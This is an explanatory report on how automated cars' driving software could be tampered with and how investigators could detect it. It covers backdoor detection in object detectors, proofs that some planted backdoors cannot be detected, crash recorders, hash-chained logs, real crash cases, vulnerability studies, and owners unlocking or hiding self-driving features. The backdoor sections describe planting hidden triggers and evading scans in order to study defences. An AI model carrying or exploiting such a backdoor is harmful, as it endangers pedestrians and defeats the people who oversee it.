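### Searching the model for a backdoor

If the trigger is unlikely to appear in tests, a company can examine the model for traces of it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop such methods. Research teams received collections of models and competed to identify the ones with backdoors.

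Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches to detecting tampered models. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models and when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would make the model give a particular wrong answer. If a small pattern works on many different images, it may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

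The methods often failed on models unlike those their designers had prepared for. One team's detector did well on the third round of image classifiers but poorly on the second and fourth. Some later entries performed more consistently across rounds. Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops on its own by learning a misleading shortcut, such as linking cows with grass. A scan may flag one of these even though nobody tampered with the model, but an attacker could still exploit it.

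Most of this research concerned models that give one answer for a whole image. A pedestrian detector gives many answers per image, each with a position, which makes the search for a trigger harder. *ODSCAN* (2024), from a team that took part in TrojAI, adapts trigger inversion to object detectors.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect every object in a scene, and it classified every model as clean, missing every backdoor. ODSCAN searches for a different kind of attack, in which a local trigger makes the model label one kind of object as another.

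DistScan checks a model for a backdoor without needing the trigger or the model's weights. A detector first makes many overlapping guesses, then discards most of them before reporting its list of objects. DistScan runs the model on clean images, counts the labels among the guesses before any are discarded, and compares each label's share with its share of the training data. Planting a backdoor during training tends to shift these proportions, even when no trigger is present.

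To measure the shift between the two sets of shares, P and Q, DistScan first averages them to get M, then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if each class has the same share of the training data as of the raw guesses, and 1 if the two sets of shares have nothing in common. If people make up 30% of the objects in the training data but only 20% of the raw guesses, and everything else counts as one class, the divergence is about 0.01. DistScan flags a model when the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

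Wang and colleagues tested 216 models with backdoors and 72 clean ones across two detector designs and two sets of everyday photographs. The table pools their results and includes MIA, an older method that works on only one of the designs.

| Effect of the trigger | DistScan: backdoors found | DistScan: false alarms | MIA: backdoors found | MIA: false alarms | ODSCAN: backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
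| Objects vanish | 70 of 72 | 1 of 72 | 24 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 72 |
| Objects get the wrong label | 66 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 31 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 0 of 72 |
| False objects appear | 68 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 72 |

DistScan found 94% of the backdoors overall, but these figures are probably too favourable. For each method, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same models they were testing. Each combination of design and photographs also had only 18 clean models, and finding no false alarms among 18 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

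In a wider test with other attacks and designs, DistScan averaged 0.87, MIA 0.73 and ODSCAN 0.58, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. None of the models tested came from a car, and a backdoor that affected only pedestrians in one unusual situation might shift the proportions less than an attack on the whole scene.

False alarms matter because most models are presumably clean. Suppose a carmaker screens 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, with a method that finds 94% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 clean model in 72. The method will flag about 14 clean models and probably the one with the backdoor, so only about 6% of its alarms will be correct. An alarm is still a useful reason to inspect a model more closely, but it would be a poor reason to accuse a supplier.

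Once a company confirms a backdoor, it may be unable to remove it completely. Reese and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, because a repair can damage ordinary performance or leave part of the backdoor behind. *ODPure* (2026) proposes cleaning suspicious images before the detector processes them, though it describes defences for object detectors as underdeveloped. For a car, training a replacement model on trusted data would be safer than relying on a repair, if the company can establish which data to trust.

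### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that better detection methods can't solve the whole problem. They assumed that a company hands training to a dishonest outsider, who returns a model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the outsider can switch the model's answer for any input by changing that input slightly. They described two ways to build such a backdoor, which differ in what the company can inspect.

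The first construction works for any classifier, but the change is proven to stay hidden only from a company that can run the model but can't study its internals. It uses digital signatures like those that protect software updates. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature hidden in small details. Without the private key, finding even one input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, and update systems already rely on them.

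The second construction is undetectable even with full access to the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features and one that is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start training. To tell the result from a clean model, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible, related to lattices in one case and to finding hidden patterns in random data in the other.

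Later theory has extended such results to more kinds of model under other assumptions, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

Some backdoors may still be detectable despite these proofs. Those made by altering training data often leave traces, which DistScan relies on. Nobody has shown that the second construction works for a modern pedestrian detector. The first would be awkward to use on a road, because the attacker needs precise control over the input. Distance, lighting and camera noise alter a pattern on a coat before it reaches the car's software. An intruder who could edit the camera images directly would have that control, but could then hide a pedestrian without a backdoor.

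The proofs mean that a clean scan can't establish that a model from an untrusted source is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead. The company could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the method doesn't suit a company that relies on the supplier to design the procedure.

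They also considered two ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may fail, since they showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can mask the hidden signal, but only if the company knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Too little noise leaves the backdoor working, and too much could make the model worse at recognising people.

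## Logs and crash investigation

If altered software passes every test, a crash may be the first sign of tampering. Investigators would need to know which software the car was running, what it detected and what it planned to do. The recorders required by regulation store little of this information. Many automated cars store much more, but the manufacturer usually controls that data, and in two prominent cases investigators did not get all of it when they needed it.

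### Telling tampering from an ordinary fault

When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an onlooker can't tell whether the detector made an ordinary mistake or someone had altered it. Investigators have to compare what the car did with what its approved software would have done.

Investigators would start with the software version and a hash of the software actually running. They would need the hash because altered software can still carry the version number of the approved release. If the hash differs from the one in the manufacturer's register, the software changed after approval. Separate hashes for the model weights and the settings would show which part changed.

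A matching hash does not rule out tampering, since a program could have changed the software in memory or altered its inputs. Investigators can check for this by replaying the logged sensor data through a clean copy of the same version. Suppose the car's object list contained no pedestrian, but the clean copy detects her in 99 of 100 replays with slightly different timing. Unaltered software would have missed her only about 1% of the time, so tampering becomes a serious possibility. If the clean copy also misses her, the fault was probably in the approved release. It could be an ordinary weakness or a backdoor from training, and investigators would have to look at how the company built the model.

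The list of detected objects and the planned path help locate the failure. If the list had the pedestrian in the right place but the path passed half a metre from her, investigators need to examine the planner or the settings it uses to score paths. If the planner planned hard braking and the car kept its speed, the fault lies in the commands or the brakes. The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash this way because Uber's car had recorded its changing labels for the pedestrian and the paths it predicted for her.

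The update history narrows the search further. A fault that appears across a fleet after an update points to the release, while a fault in only one car points to that car's hardware or to someone with access to it. But the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), written by EU governments' cybersecurity officials, warns that a supplier under government pressure could deliver malicious changes through normal over-the-air updates. Such a change would look routine in the update history.

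Replay can also mislead investigators if malware like RoboTack altered the camera images before the car logged them, because the clean copy of the software would then miss the pedestrian too. An untouched lidar log would still show the pedestrian, so it helps to log each sensor's data separately and as close to the sensor as possible.

Logging everything is impractical because a 2-megapixel camera that uses 3 bytes per pixel and takes 15 frames a second produces 90 megabytes a second before compression. Cars therefore tend to hold recent data in temporary memory and save it only when something, usually a collision, triggers a recording.

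### What the required recorders keep

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the rules for event data recorders, the devices in ordinary cars that store measurements such as speed and brake use from just before and during a crash. A recorder must save this data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, when an airbag or similar device fires, or when a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

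Hitting a pedestrian may trigger none of these, because even at 50 km/h the impact changes the car's speed by less than 2 km/h. Braking at 1 g for 150 milliseconds removes about another 5 km/h, so the total stays below the threshold. A car without a pop-up bonnet or similar device could therefore kill a pedestrian without saving a crash record.

Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed for long periods. It requires a second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving, which logs when the lane-keeping system switches on, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, among other events. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes a proposal to clarify the log entry for an aborted lane change.

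The table compares what the two regulations require. Manufacturers may store more.

| Item | Crash recorder (No. 160) | Automated-driving storage (No. 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and hash | Neither | Version at each event, but no hash |
| Model version | No | Only if the software version identifies it |
| Settings | No | No |
| Sensor data | Speed, braking and similar measurements, but no video | No |
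| Detected objects | No | No |
| Planned path | No | No, only events such as an emergency manoeuvre |
| Update history | No | No, though the version may change between events |
| How long data lasts | Until retrieved or overwritten, with room for at least three events | Until newer entries replace it, with advised room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use |

A crash recorder must lock its data against overwriting after an airbag or pedestrian-protection device fires. A few more events can overwrite the data from a milder crash.

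Investigators can use the automated-driving storage to determine whether a person or the software was driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working party agreed that this and safety monitoring were main purposes, and that liability was secondary. But investigators can't tell from the storage why the software failed to brake. Its timestamps are also accurate only to one second, which is coarse for a crash like the one in Tempe, where the software changed its label for the pedestrian several times in under six seconds. Regulation No. 157 allows these systems only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it was not written for robotaxis in a city.

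Wider rules are being developed. The UN group has moved its guidance on data storage into annexes of a general regulation for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. TRL, a British transport research organisation, lists the emerging requirements as storage for a defined period, secure access for authorised parties, and protection against tampering. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) sets out a common format that companies can already adopt voluntarily. It notes that when a car has no human driver, the driving system may hold the only direct record of a collision.

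### Making edits visible

Regulation No. 157 requires protection against manipulation of the stored data but leaves the method to the manufacturer. One suitable method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each log entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

Here m_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

A toy function shows how the chain exposes an edit. Let H(h, m) be the remainder when 10h + 7m is divided by 97, and start with h_0 = 0. Suppose an intruder raises a car's detection threshold from 30% to 60%, and the car logs the change. After a crash, the intruder edits the log to show 30% again.

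| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Edited value | Hash recomputed from the edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software version | 12 | 84 | 12 | 84 |
| 2. Detection threshold (%) | 60 | 96 | 30 | 80 |
| 3. Distance to nearest object (m) | 20 | 33 | 20 | 67 |

An investigator who recomputes the second hash gets 80, but the log still holds 96. If the intruder changes the 96 to 80, the third hash should then be 67, but the log holds 33. To hide the edit, the intruder has to recompute every hash from the edit onwards.

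Someone with full control of the car can do exactly that, and the rewritten chain will be consistent from start to finish. A copy of the latest hash held outside the car defeats this, because the outside copy is 33 and the rewritten log ends in 67. It also exposes an intruder who simply cuts entries off the end, since a shortened chain is still valid by itself. (With the toy function, a second edit could easily bring the last hash back to 33, but SHA-256 rules that out in practice.)

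Sending hashes out of the car uses little data. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so sending one every second for ten hours uses about 1.2 megabytes. If the car sent one only every minute, someone could rewrite up to a minute of entries, which is far longer than most crashes last. A regulator or another independent body should also hold copies of the hashes, because if only the manufacturer has them, an employee with access to both the log and those copies could change them together.

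A hash chain protects an entry only after the car has written it. A compromised driving computer could log a false list of objects, and the chain would protect that list like any other entry. A hash also cannot restore deleted data.

### What companies must report in the United States

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators, currently 106, to report crashes involving automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) or Level 2 driver assistance. The order took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

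A company has five calendar days from learning of a crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to automated-driving crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Companies report less serious automated-driving crashes monthly, mainly those that caused more than $1,000 of property damage or in which the automated car hit something. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

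In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA kept the order in its current form and said it plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. It refused to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. A car that someone had tampered with to make it less careful would probably pass close to many people before it hit one, and companies would not have to report any of those passes.

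The duty to report also depends on the company learning of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports wants any company that can receive such data to be required to check it for crashes. NHTSA replied to such comments that its definition already covers information from any source. However, the definition applies only once the information arrives, and doesn't oblige a company to collect any.

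### Recording, preserving and disclosing

A log helps an investigation only if the car records the right data, someone preserves it unchanged until investigators need it, and whoever holds it discloses it in full. Hash chains help mostly with preservation. In two crashes, the car recorded the data but preservation or disclosure failed.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed into a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

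*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of The Washington Post, reports that right after the crash the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, containing what its cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. About two months later, a police investigator took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot.

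In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what it held, but the plaintiffs' outside expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that this could start a software update and destroy evidence. He used a copy of the computer's storage instead, and within minutes found the snapshot data and proof that Tesla had received it. A member of the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably deleted the server copy, but Tesla later said in court that it had held the data all along.

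The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the SUV. At 62 mph, a car covers 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending.

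In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The damages against it were $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

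Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the appeal in July. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, so did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. They asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. The cap would cut punitive damages to about $128 million. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

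Nobody alleged tampering with the car's driving software, but an investigator looking for it would have met the same obstacles. If an independent body had held a hash of the snapshot, the police could have known in 2019 that the snapshot existed and later checked any copy against the hash. They would still have needed someone to keep the data, so a legal duty to preserve it after any serious crash would have helped more.

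In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's car had recorded the dragging, and Cruise had preserved the video. Senior staff knew what had happened by the time the company met regulators the next day. According to a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the staff meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging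 from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody had changed the log. Regulators needed the full data, or at least an outsider who had seen it and could compare it with Cruise's account.

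### Privacy, trade secrets and independent access

Companies have reasons to resist handing over detailed logs. Records of detected objects and planned paths could help a competitor work out how a planner weighs risk, or help an attacker find situations in which the detector fails. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative.

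Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA answers that federal law prevents it from sharing protected information even with state governments, though it limits what companies can claim as confidential and reviews their claims. The agency still sees the redacted parts, but if the software version is redacted, outsiders can't tell whether crashes with pedestrians became more common after a particular release.

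The other objection is privacy, because cameras film people who never agreed to it and a car's location history can reveal where its owner worships or sees a doctor. Regulation No. 160 avoids much of this problem by not requiring video, location, date or driver details. As a result, investigators may struggle to match a recording to a particular crash or to the software installed that day.

Several organisations that commented on NHTSA's order, including Robo Shepherd and The Box Commons, asked for independent or additional verification of crash reports. The agency declined, saying that design requirements such as cryptographic audit ledgers were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that verification would delay reports it wants while evidence is fresh.

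Cars can send hashes of their log entries automatically as they drive, which avoids the delay that could arise if someone had to verify a report before the company filed it. A regulator could hold the hashes without seeing any footage or planning costs, provided the car added a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody could work out short entries by guessing. After a serious crash, the regulator could demand the underlying data under confidentiality rules and compare it with the hashes to check that the company hadn't altered it. The company might still stall, so the arrangement would need penalties for failing to produce matching data.

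Investigators also need a way to read the data without the manufacturer's help. After a fatal Model X crash in California, Fortune (2018) reported that the car stored its data in a format only Tesla could read. Outside experts have since learned to extract some of it, but greentheonly told the Washington Post that Tesla had been tightening access and that he could not now recover the data from a crash like the one in Key Largo. The same restrictions make it harder for an intruder to alter the driving computer. Giving accredited investigators read-only access to the logs would allow independent investigation while keeping that protection, though the manufacturer would have to guard this access as carefully as its signing keys.

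## What recorded attacks and vulnerabilities show

Security researchers have confirmed hundreds of flaws in cars on sale, most of them in cloud services and infotainment systems. Owners have also tampered with driver assistance, usually to get a feature they could not otherwise use. Nobody has confirmed a case of someone altering driving software to harm pedestrians, but such an attack could be hard to recognise, so one may have gone unnoticed.

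### 649 flaws in 48 cars

*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) analyses 649 flaws that the team had confirmed on real cars. The team, led from Tianjin University, ran eight hacking contests in China between January 2023 and April 2024. The contests covered 48 vehicles from 19 makers, including BMW, Tesla and Audi, and produced 592 of the flaws. Researchers reported the other 57 to the team outside the contests.

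Each contest lasted about 15 days. Contestants got a car and its phone app but no technical documents. They then had to repeat each attack on a second car of the same model that they had no legitimate access to. This makes the results better evidence than a list of theoretical weaknesses.

| Where the flaw was | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms | 245 | 37.8% |
| Infotainment systems | 208 | 32.0% |
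| Phone apps | 66 | 10.2% |
| Driver-assistance units, gateways and other control units | 46 | 7.1% |
| Networks inside the car | 31 | 4.8% |
| Telematics units | 28 | 4.3% |
| Radio parts, such as wireless keys | 15 | 2.3% |
| Charging points | 10 | 1.5% |

The 46 flaws in control units matter most for pedestrians, but that category also covers simple parts such as Bluetooth key receivers. Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for driver assistance.

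The researchers link only ten of the 649 flaws to a possible driving accident, and all ten were in control units. Five involved false GPS signals. The other five let an intruder install software of their choice, which they would have to do to make a lasting change in how a car treats pedestrians. The researchers had agreed to keep the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those five flaws was in a unit that dealt with pedestrians.

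In two of the 649 cases, a unit accepted a forged upgrade, which signature checks are meant to prevent. One was a telematics unit, and the other was in the control unit group. These are only the successful attacks. Nobody recorded how many cars the contestants tried to attack this way, so the success rate is unknown.

A much larger share, 38%, could lead to "control hijacking", which Wang and colleagues define as control over critical functions such as steering or braking. They seem to apply the term broadly, since it also covers weak passwords in phone apps that they rated low risk. They rated 55% of all the flaws low risk and nine critical, mostly because those nine affected a maker's whole range or more than 300,000 vehicles. None of the nine was in the control unit group.

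Many of the faults were simple. The contestants found 75 weak passwords, and some cars still had publicly known flaws even though patches had existed since 2017. Wang and colleagues conclude that the industry's main problem is neglect of basic security rather than an inability to stop advanced attacks.

The results are a poor guide to driverless cars, because none of the vehicles was above Level 3 and 36 of the 48 were at Level 2. The Level 2 cars averaged 11.6 flaws, compared with 5.3 at Level 3, but there were only six Level 3 cars. Twenty-eight of the vehicles were Chinese, as were most contestants. The researchers also excluded some types of attack because these involved the components of autonomous vehicles. In any case, few contestants would have tried to work out how a neural network detects people, because they had 15 days and no documents.

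### Flaws in public databases

A second study, by Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, used published reports instead of contests. It examined 413 automotive software flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024, mainly in the US National Vulnerability Database. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that the paper appeared in *Software Quality Journal* on September 12, 2026, and that the university publicised it in October.

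*Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that external applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%. About 45% had a high severity rating. Basu told gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled in about ten years.

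The Tianjin and Gothenburg teams used different sources and categories, so their agreement is some evidence that many flaws are now outside the car. But a larger share of flaws outside the car does not mean that cars' own software has become safer, because researchers may have started to look harder at websites, which they can test without buying a car.

Attackers are known to have exploited very few of the reported flaws. The US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited flaws includes only 17 from the study period that are relevant to cars, according to Öz. Some of those 17 may not have been exploited in cars, because cars share software components with phones and web servers. Basu stressed that not every reported flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to the driving controls.

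Basu and Staron's earlier study, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,663 flaws over seven years. That is about 240 a year, compared with 150 a year in the newer study. The difference doesn't show that car software improved, because these totals depend heavily on what each team decides to count.

The Gothenburg team also scanned 20 open-source projects used in cars or in developing their software, and found 827 libraries with known flaws. A library is code that developers reuse, so one flaw can spread to many products. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes similar scans of Apollo, OpenPilot and Autoware, the open driving platforms that researchers attacked in simulation. Those scans found library flaws of every severity, up to critical. Some of the flawed code could not be reached while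 the program was running, which makes those flaws much less useful to an intruder.

### What contests pay for

Prize money also affects which flaws are found. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants at the January 2026 event earned $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws in three days, or about $13,800 per flaw. Nobody attacked a driving computer on the last day. Nine of that day's 13 successful entries attacked infotainment units made by Alpine, Kenwood and Sony, and the other four attacked chargers.

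Seven of those 13 entries relied at least partly on a flaw that was already known or that another contestant had already used. If separate teams keep finding the same flaw, a criminal probably could too. The winning team installed the video game Doom on one charger by exploiting a gap between when the charger checked something and when it used it, the same kind of weakness that Synacktiv's researchers had found in Tesla's gateway.

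The last day's targets included no driving computers, but that is little evidence of how secure those computers are, because a contest that rewards flaws in infotainment units will mostly turn up flaws of that kind. To test a driving computer, researchers need a legal way to obtain one, a test bench that reproduces the signals it would receive in a car, and enough time to understand its software. A carmaker that wanted more evidence could supply the hardware and offer a prize for changing how it responds to a pedestrian dummy.

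### Devices that unlock Tesla's driving software

In the clearest recent example of tampering outside a laboratory, Tesla owners modified their own cars. Electrek's April 2026 article *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes small devices, costing about €500, that connect to a Tesla's CAN bus and switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in countries where regulators have not approved it. Buyers needed access to their car but no particular skill.

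The devices appear to unlock Tesla's own software rather than replace it, changing which approved program can run and where. If so, a signature check would find nothing wrong, because every file would be genuine. Nothing in the reports suggests that the devices alter how the software detects people or how much room it gives them. But pedestrians would still encounter a system that their country's authorities had not accepted for local roads, crossings and signs.

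Tesla found the devices by looking for unusual behaviour in its cars' logs. It then removed the feature remotely, leaving basic Autopilot. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported losing it, and some in China received notices of a permanent ban even though they had paid for the software. Electrek does not say how many cars were affected.

Tesla told owners that they would be fully liable for any accident while using such a device, and that it might refuse warranty repairs even if the device had not caused the damage. It also called the devices a cybersecurity threat. This concern is reasonable because buyers are connecting hardware from an unknown maker to a network where control units often accept any message they receive.

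Electrek accepts that Tesla was right to act but objects to the power it used. Tesla can wake a car, inspect its software and withdraw a paid feature before the owner knows. Electrek also blames Tesla for creating the demand by selling the software in places where it could not deliver it.

That demand is strong in South Korea. Only the 20% of Teslas registered there that were built in the United States can legally use Full Self-Driving, and the rest came from China, according to *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'* (Kalmowitz, 2026). Some owners of Chinese-built cars had paid more than $6,000 for it. Unauthorised modification can bring up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $13,200).

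On October 27, 2026, Seoul police announced that they had seized 21 devices and referred 80 Tesla owners to prosecutors over the alleged illegal activation of FSD, according to IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Yonhap news agency. Loynds (2026), in *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod*, says the 80 were arrested and traces the unlocking program to a Dutch developer. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* adds that the suspects had exchanged advice on hiding the activation from the car's logs. Investigators therefore can't assume that the logs in an owner's car are accurate, even when nobody meant any harm.

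The 80 owners in the police case are probably a small part of those with a motive. *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 45,000 US-built Teslas use the software in South Korea. If those cars are the 20% that qualify, roughly 180,000 others do not, and the police case covers about one in 2,250 of them. The number of owners who bought a device is unknown.

The legal cars have not had an official South Korean safety evaluation either. Tesla's country manager, Seo Young-deuk, acknowledged this in October and said the company planned to seek formal approval. The police case was about permission, and it does not establish whether the unlocked cars were more dangerous to pedestrians than the 45,000 that used the same software legally.

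### Disabled driver monitoring and emissions controls

Other devices suppress the prompts that check whether a driver is paying attention. Electrek considers these arguably more dangerous than the unlocking devices, and that seems right for pedestrians. They make it more likely that nobody will correct the software's mistakes, though they don't change how it treats pedestrians. In both the Tempe and the Key Largo crashes, the person behind the wheel had been looking at or for a phone.

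NHTSA has shut down sales of some of these products. It also wrote to Tesla to warn that a hidden configuration that reduced or removed the prompts "could lead to greater driver inattention". Electrek accuses Tesla of a double standard because its chief executive, Elon Musk, had shared videos by a promoter who Electrek says was evidently using such a device.

Tampering can become common when owners gain from it, as it did with diesel emissions controls. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks had lost their emissions controls over the previous decade, about 15% of the trucks originally certified with them. Owners wanted more power or cheaper repairs, and companies sold them equipment that reprogrammed the engine's computer. Unlike Volkswagen's cheating, which came from the manufacturer, these changes were chosen by customers, and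 they exposed other people to the exhaust.

An owner might want a less cautious car for similar reasons, since software that brakes for unclear shapes and waits for people who might cross makes journeys slower and less comfortable. A product that promised "smoother" driving could work by reducing caution around people, though its buyers might never think of it that way. No such product has appeared in the record. It would be much harder to make than an unlocking device, because its maker would have to change what the software does rather than just switch it on.

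Robotaxis largely avoid this problem because passengers don't own them and have no reason to open their computers. Operators have a commercial interest in shorter journeys, but they also face lawsuits, permit conditions and reporting duties when a car hits someone.

### No confirmed attack on pedestrians

The NIS Cooperation Group's EU risk assessment found no record, as of January 2026, of an attack directly targeting the AI systems in a car. Known incidents involving carmakers' cloud systems were mainly data theft or accidental data loss. gHale reports that one of these incidents, discovered in late 2024, had left location and contact data from about 800,000 Volkswagen group electric cars open to anyone on the internet for months.

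The assessment also warns that an attack on a car's AI would be difficult to prove or to attribute, because the systems are so complex. This affects how much the clean record can tell us. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that such an attack has happened, and d the probability that someone would have recognised and reported it. If there are no reports, the probability that an attack has happened is

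p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose p is 10%. If nine in ten attacks would come to light (d = 0.9), the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 1%. If only one in ten would (d = 0.1), the probability falls only to about 9%.

The value of d would be high for a fleet that suddenly stopped giving way at crossings, so it is safe to conclude that this hasn't happened. It would be much lower for a change to one car that took effect only in a rare situation, because police seldom have a reason to compare a car's software with the approved release.

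Reports also have to reach someone who can spot links between them. The NIS Cooperation Group recommends that EU countries consider sharing information about incidents in connected cars so that new problems are noticed sooner. Otherwise, two similar crashes in different countries might look unrelated.

Another, more comforting explanation is that few attackers have a reason to make this kind of change. Most criminals want money, and they can steal data or cars without learning how the planning software handles risk. Wang and colleagues linked 27% of the flaws they studied to possible ransomware, which locks a system until the victim pays. An extortionist might threaten to make a fleet dangerous, but would have to announce the threat to get paid. Someone who wants to injure a particular person has simpler methods. States are probably the attackers most likely to want a hidden change that lasts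 for years, and they have good reasons not to use it before a crisis.

Most of the record also comes from a time when few cars drove without a human ready to brake. A successful attack could now do more harm than five years ago, so the record is a weaker guide to what someone might attempt.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Governments have mostly responded by regulating how manufacturers manage security. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system to get type approval for a vehicle. The system must cover development, production and the years after sale. The manufacturer must identify risks, including those from suppliers, show how it has reduced them, watch for new attacks and respond to them. It must report to the approval authority at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and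 to all new vehicles since July 2024.

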